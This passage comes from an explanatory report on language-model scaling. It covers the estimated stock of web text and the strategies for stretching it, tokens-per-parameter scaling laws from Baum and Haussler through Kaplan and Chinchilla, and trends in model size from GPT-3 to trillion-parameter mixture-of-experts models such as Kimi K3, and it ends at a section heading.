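The index could be several times larger than that, so their median estimate is higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then made two adjustments. Only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, and a developer can use the good part more than once, which they count as three to five times as much text. With middle values, the effective stock is

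510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand by combining the past trend in data set size with a projection based on training compute. They expect a model to use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median date of 2028. This would happen a year or two sooner if developers train models on more text than is optimal for their size, as many do to make them cheaper to run.

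Later data sets have followed this forecast closely. If data sets grow 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, they will reach 400 trillion in early 2028, or in early 2027 if they grow 3.7-fold a year. At either rate, even a stock ten times larger would be used up within another three years.

Villalobos and colleagues did not conclude that progress would stop. They expected developers to find other sources of data before public text ran out.

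### Repeating and rewriting text

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text again. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating text made up for removing up to three quarters of it. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, repeating the smaller collections to reach that number. Ten passes through 10 billion pairs did about as well on the usual tests as one pass through 100 billion, but a hundred passes through 1 billion raised the ImageNet error to 29.6 percent. Repetition can therefore replace only a limited amount of new data, and the forecast of 2028 already takes it into account.

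Rewriting training text seems to work better than repeating it. *Kimi K2* reports that good human text is becoming scarce, and describes using a language model to rephrase articles in different styles and checking that the meaning stayed the same. The paper also describes a test in which an early version of the model was trained on the same material in three forms and then asked short factual questions.

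| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original text, read ten times | 23.8% |
| One rephrased version, read ten times | 27.4% |
| Ten rephrased versions, each read once | 28.9% |

This was a single test on an unfinished model, and in practice the team rephrased each large collection at most twice. Rephrasing adds no facts, but it helps a model learn what the original contains and is most useful for reliable texts that are scarce.

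Selecting text more carefully is another way to get more from each token. Villalobos and colleagues expected only modest gains from it, but Patel and Han's experiments, in which newer text saved more compute than newer model recipes, suggest the gains could be larger. Strict selection also discards text, so it can use up the stock faster even as it makes each token more useful.

### Text written by models

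Language models can also write new training text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, about as much as the largest training sets contain. But when researchers train each new model on the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduces the problem.

In 2001, Banko and Brill found that adding machine-labeled text helped only up to a point. They trained ten classifiers on a million words of correct text, had them label more text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent with 100 million words of this added text, then fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. The classifiers agreed mainly on easy cases, so the added text was not representative of the language. Li and Deng rejected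 machine labels for ImageNet, arguing that machine-made data can be no better than the best algorithms of the time.

That argument fails where a program can check the answers. A model may get a mathematics problem wrong nine times in ten, but if software discards the wrong solutions, the remaining ones are better than the model's average output. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that synthetic data had already succeeded in mathematics, programming and games. They were less sure about ordinary writing, which is harder to check.

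### Other media and private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. Adding these to the web's 510 trillion tokens of text gives about four times as much data as the text alone. If all of it were equally useful, the supply would last about 20 months longer with training data growing 2.4-fold a year, so they judged that images and video would not prevent a shortage. Scientific measurements, such as genetic sequences, are far more plentiful, but nobody knows how much a language model would learn from them.

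Social media platforms and messaging services each hold roughly another quadrillion tokens. Using this text would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues consider its use unlikely because it would gravely violate users' privacy, and because the text is on average worse than public web pages and belongs to competing companies.

### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, the approach behind TD-Gammon, a model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. For a language model, the task may be a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a test. The developer has to supply tasks and a way to score the attempts, but not worked solutions.

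In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model that had learned only to predict text by rewarding it for correct final answers, without showing it any human reasoning. The share of problems it solved on a single try from a demanding American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Kimi K2's developers extended the approach to practical tasks in which the model used real and simulated software tools. When no program could check the result, the model graded its own answers against a written list of criteria, which is a weaker test.

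Both models first trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Without that training they would hardly ever have solved a problem, and reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never succeeds. Reinforcement learning has therefore reduced the need for human examples of difficult work more than the need for ordinary text.

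## How much data does each parameter need?

Researchers have given very different answers to this question. In the late 1980s, theorists suggested about ten training examples for each parameter. In 2012 AlexNet worked well with one image for every 50 parameters, and many recent language models are trained on hundreds of tokens per parameter or more. The answers differ partly because researchers' goals shifted from avoiding overfitting when examples were scarce to getting the most out of a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now also consider the cost of running the finished model.

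### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, asked when a network that fits its training examples will also do well on new ones. They considered networks that sort inputs into two classes. There are 2^m ways to label m examples. Baum and Haussler proved that a network with W weights (including thresholds) and N units, not counting inputs, can produce at most

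(2.718 × N × m / W)^W

of these labelings when m is larger than W. Once m is well above W, this is a tiny share of all the possible labelings. If the network still manages to match the correct one, luck is an unlikely explanation, and it has probably found a real pattern.

From this they derived a sufficient number of examples. Let ε be the share of errors one is willing to accept on new cases. Suppose the network classifies at least 1 − ε/2 of its training examples correctly, and the number of examples is at least

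m = (32W / ε) × ln(32N / ε)

The network will then almost certainly get at most a fraction ε of new cases from the same source wrong. Baum and Haussler also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, any training method given fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes fail on some problems.

Baum and Haussler considered the factor of 32 a large overestimate and doubted that the logarithm mattered in practice. Without the 32 and the logarithm, the number of examples needed is W/ε, or ten per weight for an error of 10 percent. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already proposed the same rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler thought it worked fairly well.

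NETtalk had far fewer examples than the rule requires. Its first training text contained about 5,000 letters, or 0.3 per weight, yet the network got 78 percent of the sounds in new words right. For an error of 22 percent, the rule of thumb gives 84,000 examples and the full formula gives 26 million. The gap is probably mainly because the theorem has to hold for every possible problem, including ones with no helpful structure, while English spelling is regular enough for a network to learn from far fewer examples. NETtalk also doesn't quite fit the theorem, which covers units with only two possible outputs.

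### Twenty-five slices of speech per weight

Ten years later, Ellis and Morgan measured the best ratio directly. They trained networks with a single hidden layer to recognize the speech sounds in news broadcasts. Each network took nine slices of sound at a time as input and assigned one of 54 phonetic categories. Hidden layers ranged from 500 to 4,000 units and training sets from about 9 to 74 hours, doubling at each step. Increasing network size and training data together kept lowering the error, though the gains shrank for the largest systems.

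Training time is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so training a large network on a little speech can take as long as training a small network on a lot. Ellis and Morgan found that, for a given training time, the best networks had about 25 slices of speech per parameter.

One network in a talk by Ellis (1998), *SPRACH/Broadcast News*, was close to this ratio. It received 13 numbers for each of the nine slices, or 117 inputs, and had 2,000 hidden units:

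117 × 2,000 + 2,000 × 54 = 342,000 weights

The network learned from 37 hours of speech. If the slices were 16 milliseconds apart, that is 8.3 million slices, or 24 per weight. It got 36.7 percent of words wrong. A later network with 8,000 hidden units and 142 hours of speech had nearly the same ratio of slices to weights. It took 21 days to train and got 31.6 percent of words wrong. Assuming nothing else changed, about 15 times as much computation reduced errors by 14 percent.

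### More parameters than images

AlexNet had 60 million parameters, so the rule of ten examples per weight would have required 600 million training images, but it had 1.2 million. A network of that size could also have memorized the labels. Choosing one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so all the labels together came to about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter.

Krizhevsky and colleagues made memorizing harder by training on randomly shifted and mirrored sections of each image. This gave 2,048 versions of every image, although the versions were very similar. Dropout and weight decay also reduced overfitting.

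The number of parameters also turned out to be a poor guide to how badly a network overfits. Training begins with small random weights and changes them gradually, so it reaches only some of the settings a network could take. Theorists in the 1990s found limits on the error that depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. In an experiment that decade, a face-recognition network with 364 times as many parameters as training examples did better on new faces than smaller networks did. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) cites later experiments as evidence that a network's capacity may explain how well it memorizes, but not how well it handles new cases.

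### Better sizes for each amount of data

A network can therefore learn with far fewer examples than parameters, but some sizes still work better than others. Hestness and colleagues, at Baidu, looked for the best size by dividing large data sets into portions, each about twice as large as the one before. For each portion they searched for the network that made the fewest errors on new examples. The experiments took about 50 years of computing time on a single graphics processor. Both the error and the best network size followed power laws:

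error ∝ examples^(−b)

parameters ∝ examples^p

| Task | b | Fewer errors per doubling of data | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.13 | 8% | |
| Predicting words | 0.07 | 4% | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Predicting characters | 0.09 | 6% | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Classifying images | 0.31 | 19% | 0.57 |
| Recognizing speech | 0.30 | 19% | |

For word and character prediction, "errors" in this table means the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. For speech, the exponent means that ten times as much data halves the error. That is somewhat better than the 40 percent reduction Baidu reported in 2015 for a network of fixed size, but the new experiments counted wrong characters instead of wrong words.

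Since p was always below 1, the best network size grew more slowly than the amount of data. With p = 0.69, the best network for ten times as much text is about five times as large, so the number of examples per parameter doubles. Under this law, the best ratio of examples to parameters depends on the size of the data set.

Speech networks of fixed size stopped improving once they had enough training data. The limit was about 170 hours of speech for a network with 1.7 million parameters and about 860 hours for one with 6 million.

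### OpenAI's case for larger models

Three years later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for transformers. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and measured the loss, the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token). With N for parameters and D for tokens, they found

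loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 when only model size limits performance

loss ≈ (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 when only data limits it

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5 percent, and doubling the data lowers it by about 6 percent. To avoid overfitting, a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data. In Baidu's word-prediction experiments, a network eight times as large corresponded to about 20 times as much data.

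Kaplan and colleagues then asked how to divide a fixed amount of training compute, C, between model size, N, and training data, D. They used the approximation C ≈ 6ND, which leaves out the work of comparing tokens in the attention layers. This work is small when the number of tokens a model processes at once is much less than 12 times the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. For a model 8,192 values wide, it adds about 1 percent to the total at 1,024 tokens but doubles it at 98,000.

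They estimated the best division as

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

Kaplan and colleagues found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times as large but use only about twice as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this looks odd at first, because the exponent for data is larger than the one for size. But large models learned more from each token, so it was best to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

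Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Gopher, a 2021 model from the AI laboratory DeepMind, used 1.1 tokens per parameter, and MT-NLG, with 530 billion parameters, used only 0.5.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revisited the question with more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways. One was to train models of each size for several different lengths of time and pick the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. If a model was too small or too large for its budget, its loss was higher, so the best size lay at the bottom of a valley. They also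 fitted a formula to all the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited training data. The three methods gave N ∝ C^0.50, C^0.49 and C^0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow about equally fast, each roughly 3.2-fold for a tenfold increase in compute.

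To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 percent correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. It also beat GPT-3 and MT-NLG on most of the tests they shared.

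This was the only direct comparison at full scale. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute, so even their law may overestimate it. Extended to larger models, the law gives 21 trillion tokens for a trillion parameters and 216 trillion tokens, about half of the world's estimated stock of usable text, for 10 trillion parameters.

The fitted formula had an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that it implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to 20. They recovered 240 of the original results from a published graph by reading each dot's position and color, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

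loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

and its best ratio is again about 20. It can be used to compare Gopher with Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data. Chinchilla's smaller size cost it 0.031, but the extra tokens saved it 0.057.

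The best size for a given compute budget is the point where making the model 1 percent larger would reduce the loss exactly as much as adding 1 percent more data. For the formula, this means

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

With Chinchilla's compute of 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, the solution is 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, or 18 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why this ratio hardly depends on compute. If α and β are equal, the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/α) for any amount of compute. In the corrected formula, α and β differ slightly, so a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the best ratio by about 16 percent.

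The ratio of 20 is less general than the idea of equal growth. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that a lower ratio was best for higher-quality training text. The formula may also need revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that combines features of both laws and that predicted losses more accurately than Hoffmann's in most of the paper's comparisons.

### Why the two laws disagreed

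Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which developers usually lower toward the end of training. Kaplan's team at OpenAI had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used measurements taken partway through, when the learning rate was still high, to judge shorter runs. These measurements understated how well a model could perform when trained on less data.

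In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced OpenAI's approach on web text, then changed one part after another. The table shows the exponent a in N ∝ C^a after each change.

| Setup | a | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|
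| OpenAI's approach | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the last layer's work | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch and step sizes tuned to each model, constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first reproduction gave 0.84 instead of 0.73 because Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 and then adjusted it for batch size.

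Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computation in the network's last layer, which produces a probability for every possible token. That layer accounts for about 10 percent of the computation in the larger models tested but up to 90 percent in the smallest. They had also used the same warmup, a period in which the learning rate rises from zero, for models of every size. It lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made the best amount of data seem to grow slowly with compute. The batches were also too large for small models, which completed only a few hundred steps.

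Lowering the learning rate improved the models but barely changed the best division of compute, so Hoffmann's explanation was mostly wrong even though the Chinchilla law held up. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. It used Hoffmann's formula to generate losses for small models, left out the parameters in the tables that convert tokens into numbers, and obtained an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Both studies attribute most of the disagreement to small models, where how parameters and compute are counted matters most.

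### Why developers now use far more tokens

A ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but training is only part of the cost. A dense model needs about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes in use, so

lifetime compute ≈ 6ND + 2N × tokens processed in use

Training on extra data adds computation once, while a smaller model saves computation every time someone uses it. The corrected formula shows how far a developer could shrink Chinchilla without raising its loss.

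| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 140 billion FLOP |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 70 billion FLOP |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 31 × 10²³ FLOP | 35 billion FLOP |

Halving the model's size raises the training compute by 30 percent, or 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but saves 70 billion FLOP per token when the model is used. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words (about 133 billion tokens) a day in early 2024, and at that rate it would take 19 days to reach that total.

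According to the formula, the next halving requires much more data, and below about 11 billion parameters no amount would be enough. The figures in the last row of the table are rough because they are well outside the range of the original experiments, which used at most 500 billion tokens.

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls models designed this way inference-optimal, where inference means using a finished model. Others call them overtrained, a term unrelated to overfitting. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes ratios far above 20 as a deliberate choice to make models cheap to run.

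For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio of training data to parameters depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only the active ones, those the model uses for a given token.

| Model | Year | Type | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | dense | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 1.7 |
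| Chinchilla | 2022 | dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3, largest | 2024 | dense | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 3, small | 2024 | dense | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Qwen3, largest dense | 2025 | dense | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3, largest | 2025 | MoE | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 |
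| Kimi K2 | 2025 | MoE | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 16 | 480 |

Developers usually train small and large versions of a model on the same text, so the smallest versions have the highest ratios. The largest version of Llama 3 had only about twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Kimi K2's ratio is below 20 if all its parameters are counted, and far above 20 if only the active ones are. Neither figure is quite comparable to Chinchilla's, because Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models.

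### The square root of compute

The formula C ≈ 6ND also connects model size with Moore's law. When compute grows, that growth has to be shared between parameters and data. If each quantity grows steadily,

1 / doubling time of compute = 1 / doubling time of parameters + 1 / doubling time of data

If parameters and data grow in equal proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, so each takes twice as long to double as compute does.

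Suppose a laboratory spends the same sum on every training run, and computing power per dollar doubles every 24 months. Its training compute then doubles every 24 months, but under Hoffmann's law its best model size doubles only every 48. To match Moore's law by doubling parameters every 24 months, the laboratory would have to double its compute every 12, which takes larger budgets, longer runs or faster gains in hardware. Under Kaplan's law, which gives parameters a larger share of the added compute, model size would double every 33 months on a constant budget.

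The historical record fits an equal split of compute growth between parameters and data fairly well. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010. With an equal split, parameters would double every 43 months. Villalobos and colleagues measured a parameter doubling time of 39.1 months for the years up to 2018.

The match is weaker when both series cover the same period. Compute grew much faster after 2010, doubling every 5.6 months. Combining the rates before and after 2010 gives an average doubling time of about 16 months from 1952 to 2018. If parameters and data had contributed equally to that growth, parameters would have doubled every 32 months. By this measure, parameters accounted for about 41 percent of the growth in compute.

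Standard image collections doubled in size every 40 months between 1989 and 2012, and text collections doubled every 45 months between 1964 and 2001. Combined with a doubling time of 39.1 months for parameters, these rates imply that compute doubled every 20 or 21 months. This separate estimate is close to the measured 21.3 months.

These trends do not show that early researchers divided their compute well. The compute trend before 2010 comes from a small sample of models, and the parameter trend comes from a different sample. Most of these models were not transformers. Many reused weights or passed over their data dozens of times, so 6ND does not estimate their training compute accurately. The equal shares are inferred from these trends, and the close match before 2010 could partly be a coincidence.

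## How has model size grown since 2016?

Model sizes roughly kept pace with Moore's law from 2000 until 2016–18, when language models began to grow much faster. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or a doubling about every 2.3 months, compared with every two years under Moore's law.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that model size doubled every 4.2 months from 2018 to 2022, based on 129 models, compared with every 39.1 months up to 2018. Language models accounted for most of the growth, while vision models grew moderately and the growth of game-playing models slowed. An earlier analysis had found a similar acceleration in training compute around 2015. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that growth in model size sped up later because researchers were turning to language models, which have many parameters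 relative to their training compute.

| Models | Number of models | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952–2018 | 109 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| All, 2018–2022 | 129 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| Up to 20 billion parameters, 2018–2022 | 102 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| From 70 billion parameters, 2018–2022 | 27 | no trend | 0.00 |

The last two rows split the recent models by size, because the data contained almost none between 20 and 70 billion parameters. Model sizes doubled every 8 months below this gap and did not grow above it. The doubling time of 4.2 months therefore partly reflects the arrival of a group of very large models from 2020 on. Even doubling every 8 months is about five times as fast as the rate before 2018. However, Villalobos and colleagues warn that dividing a small sample by both date and size can produce patterns that mean little.

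### The gap between 20 and 70 billion parameters

Villalobos and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the gap by simulating 10,000 data sets in which model sizes grew steadily with random scatter. They put the probability of such a wide gap at about 1 in 100,000, although 10,000 simulations are too few to estimate so small a probability precisely. For language models alone, the probability was 1 in 50. The gap also looked emptier than it was because they counted only the largest model from each paper, which left out a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM and a 39-billion-parameter version of the Korean model HyperCLOVA.

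"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" (2022) favors two explanations for the scarcity of language models with between 20 and 70 billion parameters. The first is that a model of about 20 billion parameters was the largest that developers could train on a single server. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model takes up 320 GB, the combined memory of a server with eight 40 GB chips. A larger model has to run across several servers, which exchange data more slowly than chips within one server do, and adapting the software takes a lot of work. Once a team has done that work, going from 40 to 60 billion parameters may cost less than going from 20 to 40 billion did, so there is little reason to stop just above the limit.

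Developers who corresponded with Villalobos and colleagues did not describe this limit as a major factor in their training decisions. EleutherAI, a research collective, said it stopped at 20 billion parameters for a related reason. A trained model of that size fits on one graphics processor, but a model with 40 billion parameters does not.

The other explanation is competition with GPT-3, which was ten times as large as any earlier language model. Researchers who wanted to generate better text than GPT-3 needed either a comparably large model or a new idea, while those with other goals could keep using small models. Consistent with this, most models above the gap were notable for setting records in generating English or Chinese text, while those below it were more often notable for a new method, a different task or a less common language.

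Villalobos and colleagues considered this the better-supported explanation, although it does not by itself explain why no gap followed Word2Vec, which was also ten times as large as earlier language models. They suggested that GPT-3 differed because it raised the cost of training so much and because scaling laws had given developers a reason to build large models. By 2022 the gap had narrowed from a factor of ten to 3.5, and they expected it to close within a couple of years.

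### Mixture-of-experts models

Several of the largest models in these data, including Google's GShard and Switch, were mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which can store far more parameters than they use for any one token. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces most of these blocks with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router to choose among them.

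Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description published with a model of July 2026, lists 896 experts per layer in all but one of the model's 93 layers. When a token, represented by a list of numbers x, reaches such a layer, the following happens:

1. The router multiplies x by a small matrix of learned weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. It selects the 16 experts with the highest scores.
3. Those 16 experts process the token, as do two shared experts that process every token.
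4. The layer adds up the results, giving each selected expert a weight g that depends on its score.

In simplified form, the output is

output = shared experts(x) + g₁ × E₁(x) + … + g₁₆ × E₁₆(x)

where E₁ to E₁₆ are the selected experts. The next layer has its own router and its own experts, so two tokens that share an expert in one layer may separate in the next. Back-propagation trains the router through the weights g. If an expert's output helps to reduce the error, its score for similar tokens rises.

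This creates a risk that a few experts receive most of the tokens, learn faster than the rest and then receive even more. The neglected experts learn little, and the chips that store them sit idle. Developers usually correct the imbalance with small adjustments, but they have to tune the strength of these. Moonshot AI's model announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes assigning tokens directly from the distribution of the router's scores, which leaves nothing to tune.

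The published dimensions show where Kimi K3's parameters are. Its experts work on a compressed version of x with 3,584 numbers, and each has an inner layer of 3,072 units. If an expert has three weight matrices, as is usual with this type of activation function, then

3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters per expert

33 million × 896 experts × 92 layers ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters stored

33 million × 16 experts × 92 layers ≈ 49 billion parameters used per token

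Moonshot reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The selectable experts hold about 97 percent of the parameters, and each token uses fewer than 2 percent of these experts. Of the active parameters, 55 billion are in parts that every token passes through, such as the attention layers and the shared experts.

A model's total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, while its active count determines how much computation it does per token. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations to process a token, at two operations per active parameter, while GPT-3 needed 350 billion. But running Kimi K3 requires storing all 2.8 trillion of its parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, and Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips. An MoE model can therefore have more parameters than a dense model but use fewer of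 them for each token.

### Leading models shrank in 2023 and 2024

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, according to The Decoder. The following month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the race for more parameters with the earlier race for higher clock speeds, which had stalled in the mid-2000s.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. He concluded that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, and estimated about 200 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If growth had continued at the pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the leading models would have had close to 10 trillion.

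Models with published sizes provide the most direct evidence. The best open-weight models at the time, whose parameters anyone can download, were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined index of benchmarks.

Erdil estimated the sizes of the closed models from their speed and price. Chips have to read a model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, so a smaller model can usually generate text faster and more cheaply on the same hardware.

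| Model | Tokens written per second | Price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil estimated that GPT-4o is about one eighth the size of GPT-4, though he thought this could easily be off by a factor of two. He calculated how fast and how cheaply smaller versions of GPT-4 would run on Nvidia's H200 chips at $3 per chip-hour, and a version of about that size matched GPT-4o's speed and price.

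Erdil's estimate could be off by more for a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, because speed depends mainly on active parameters. Erdil compared GPT-4o with scaled-down copies of GPT-4. If OpenAI instead reduced the share of parameters that each token uses, GPT-4o could be just as fast with a much larger total. Prices also depend on profit margins, which outsiders can only guess. The evidence that leading models became cheaper to run is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular parameter count.

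Erdil attributes the change partly to demand. So many people began to use these models that running them became a large share of the cost, which favored smaller models trained on more data. For example, Llama 2 and Llama 3 both had 70-billion-parameter versions, but Meta trained the Llama 3 version with much more compute. Developers also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, often from text the large model has written. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both probably distilled.

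The shift from Kaplan's scaling law to Hoffmann's also favored smaller models and more data. The arrival of models that reason at length before answering had the same effect, because speed matters much more if a model writes, for example, ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees. Finally, developers had begun to spend compute on generating training data, which let them use more compute without enlarging the model.

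Erdil did not expect the shrinking to last, because developers could switch to Hoffmann's law only once and demand was unlikely to jump as sharply again. Better chips would also make larger models affordable. He gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

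He expected slow growth mainly for economic reasons. He estimated that 2024 hardware could already run a model with 100 trillion parameters, but at about $3,000 per million tokens, a price at which a customer might as well hire a person. He guessed that models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters would do better by reasoning for longer.

### The return to trillions of parameters

At OpenAI, growth did not resume as soon as Erdil had expected. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was widely seen as a disappointment, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Each major GPT model before GPT-5 had used roughly 100 times as much compute as its predecessor, but GPT-5, released that summer, used less for its main training run than GPT-4.5 had.

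The article's main explanation is a shortage of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025. Continuing the old trend would have required a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have occupied about half of those processors for three months. OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason offered similar gains for much less compute. Josh You did not expect a training run of that size until 2027.

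Developers of open-weight models, whose sizes are public, resumed building larger models sooner. In 2025, Kimi K2 had 1 trillion total parameters, of which 32 billion were active. Mistral Large 4 also has 1 trillion, with 49 billion active, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. Kimi K3 raised the record for open models to 2.8 trillion, with 104 billion active, roughly triple both of Kimi K2's counts from a year earlier.

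Moonshot AI's October 2026 model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has as many parameters as Kimi K3 but was trained with much more reinforcement learning, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. It scored 61.2 percent on the company's test of long programming tasks, compared with 55.95 percent for Kimi K3. Developers can thus release stronger models every few months without making each one larger.

Elon Musk's company xAI seems to have shrunk its models and then enlarged them again. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for the older model. But in June 2026, Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* reported that a new 1.5-trillion-parameter model was about three times as large as the one xAI was then offering,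 which implies only about 0.5 trillion for the latter.

The 1.5-trillion-parameter model became the basis for Grok 4.5. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026) reports that Musk said in July that its successor, Grok 4.6, would have 2 trillion parameters and run almost as fast. In April he had mentioned two larger models in training, with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, but Grok 5 was still unreleased in early December, months after its planned date. These figures come from Musk's remarks, which don't distinguish total from active parameters.

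### Estimating the size of closed models

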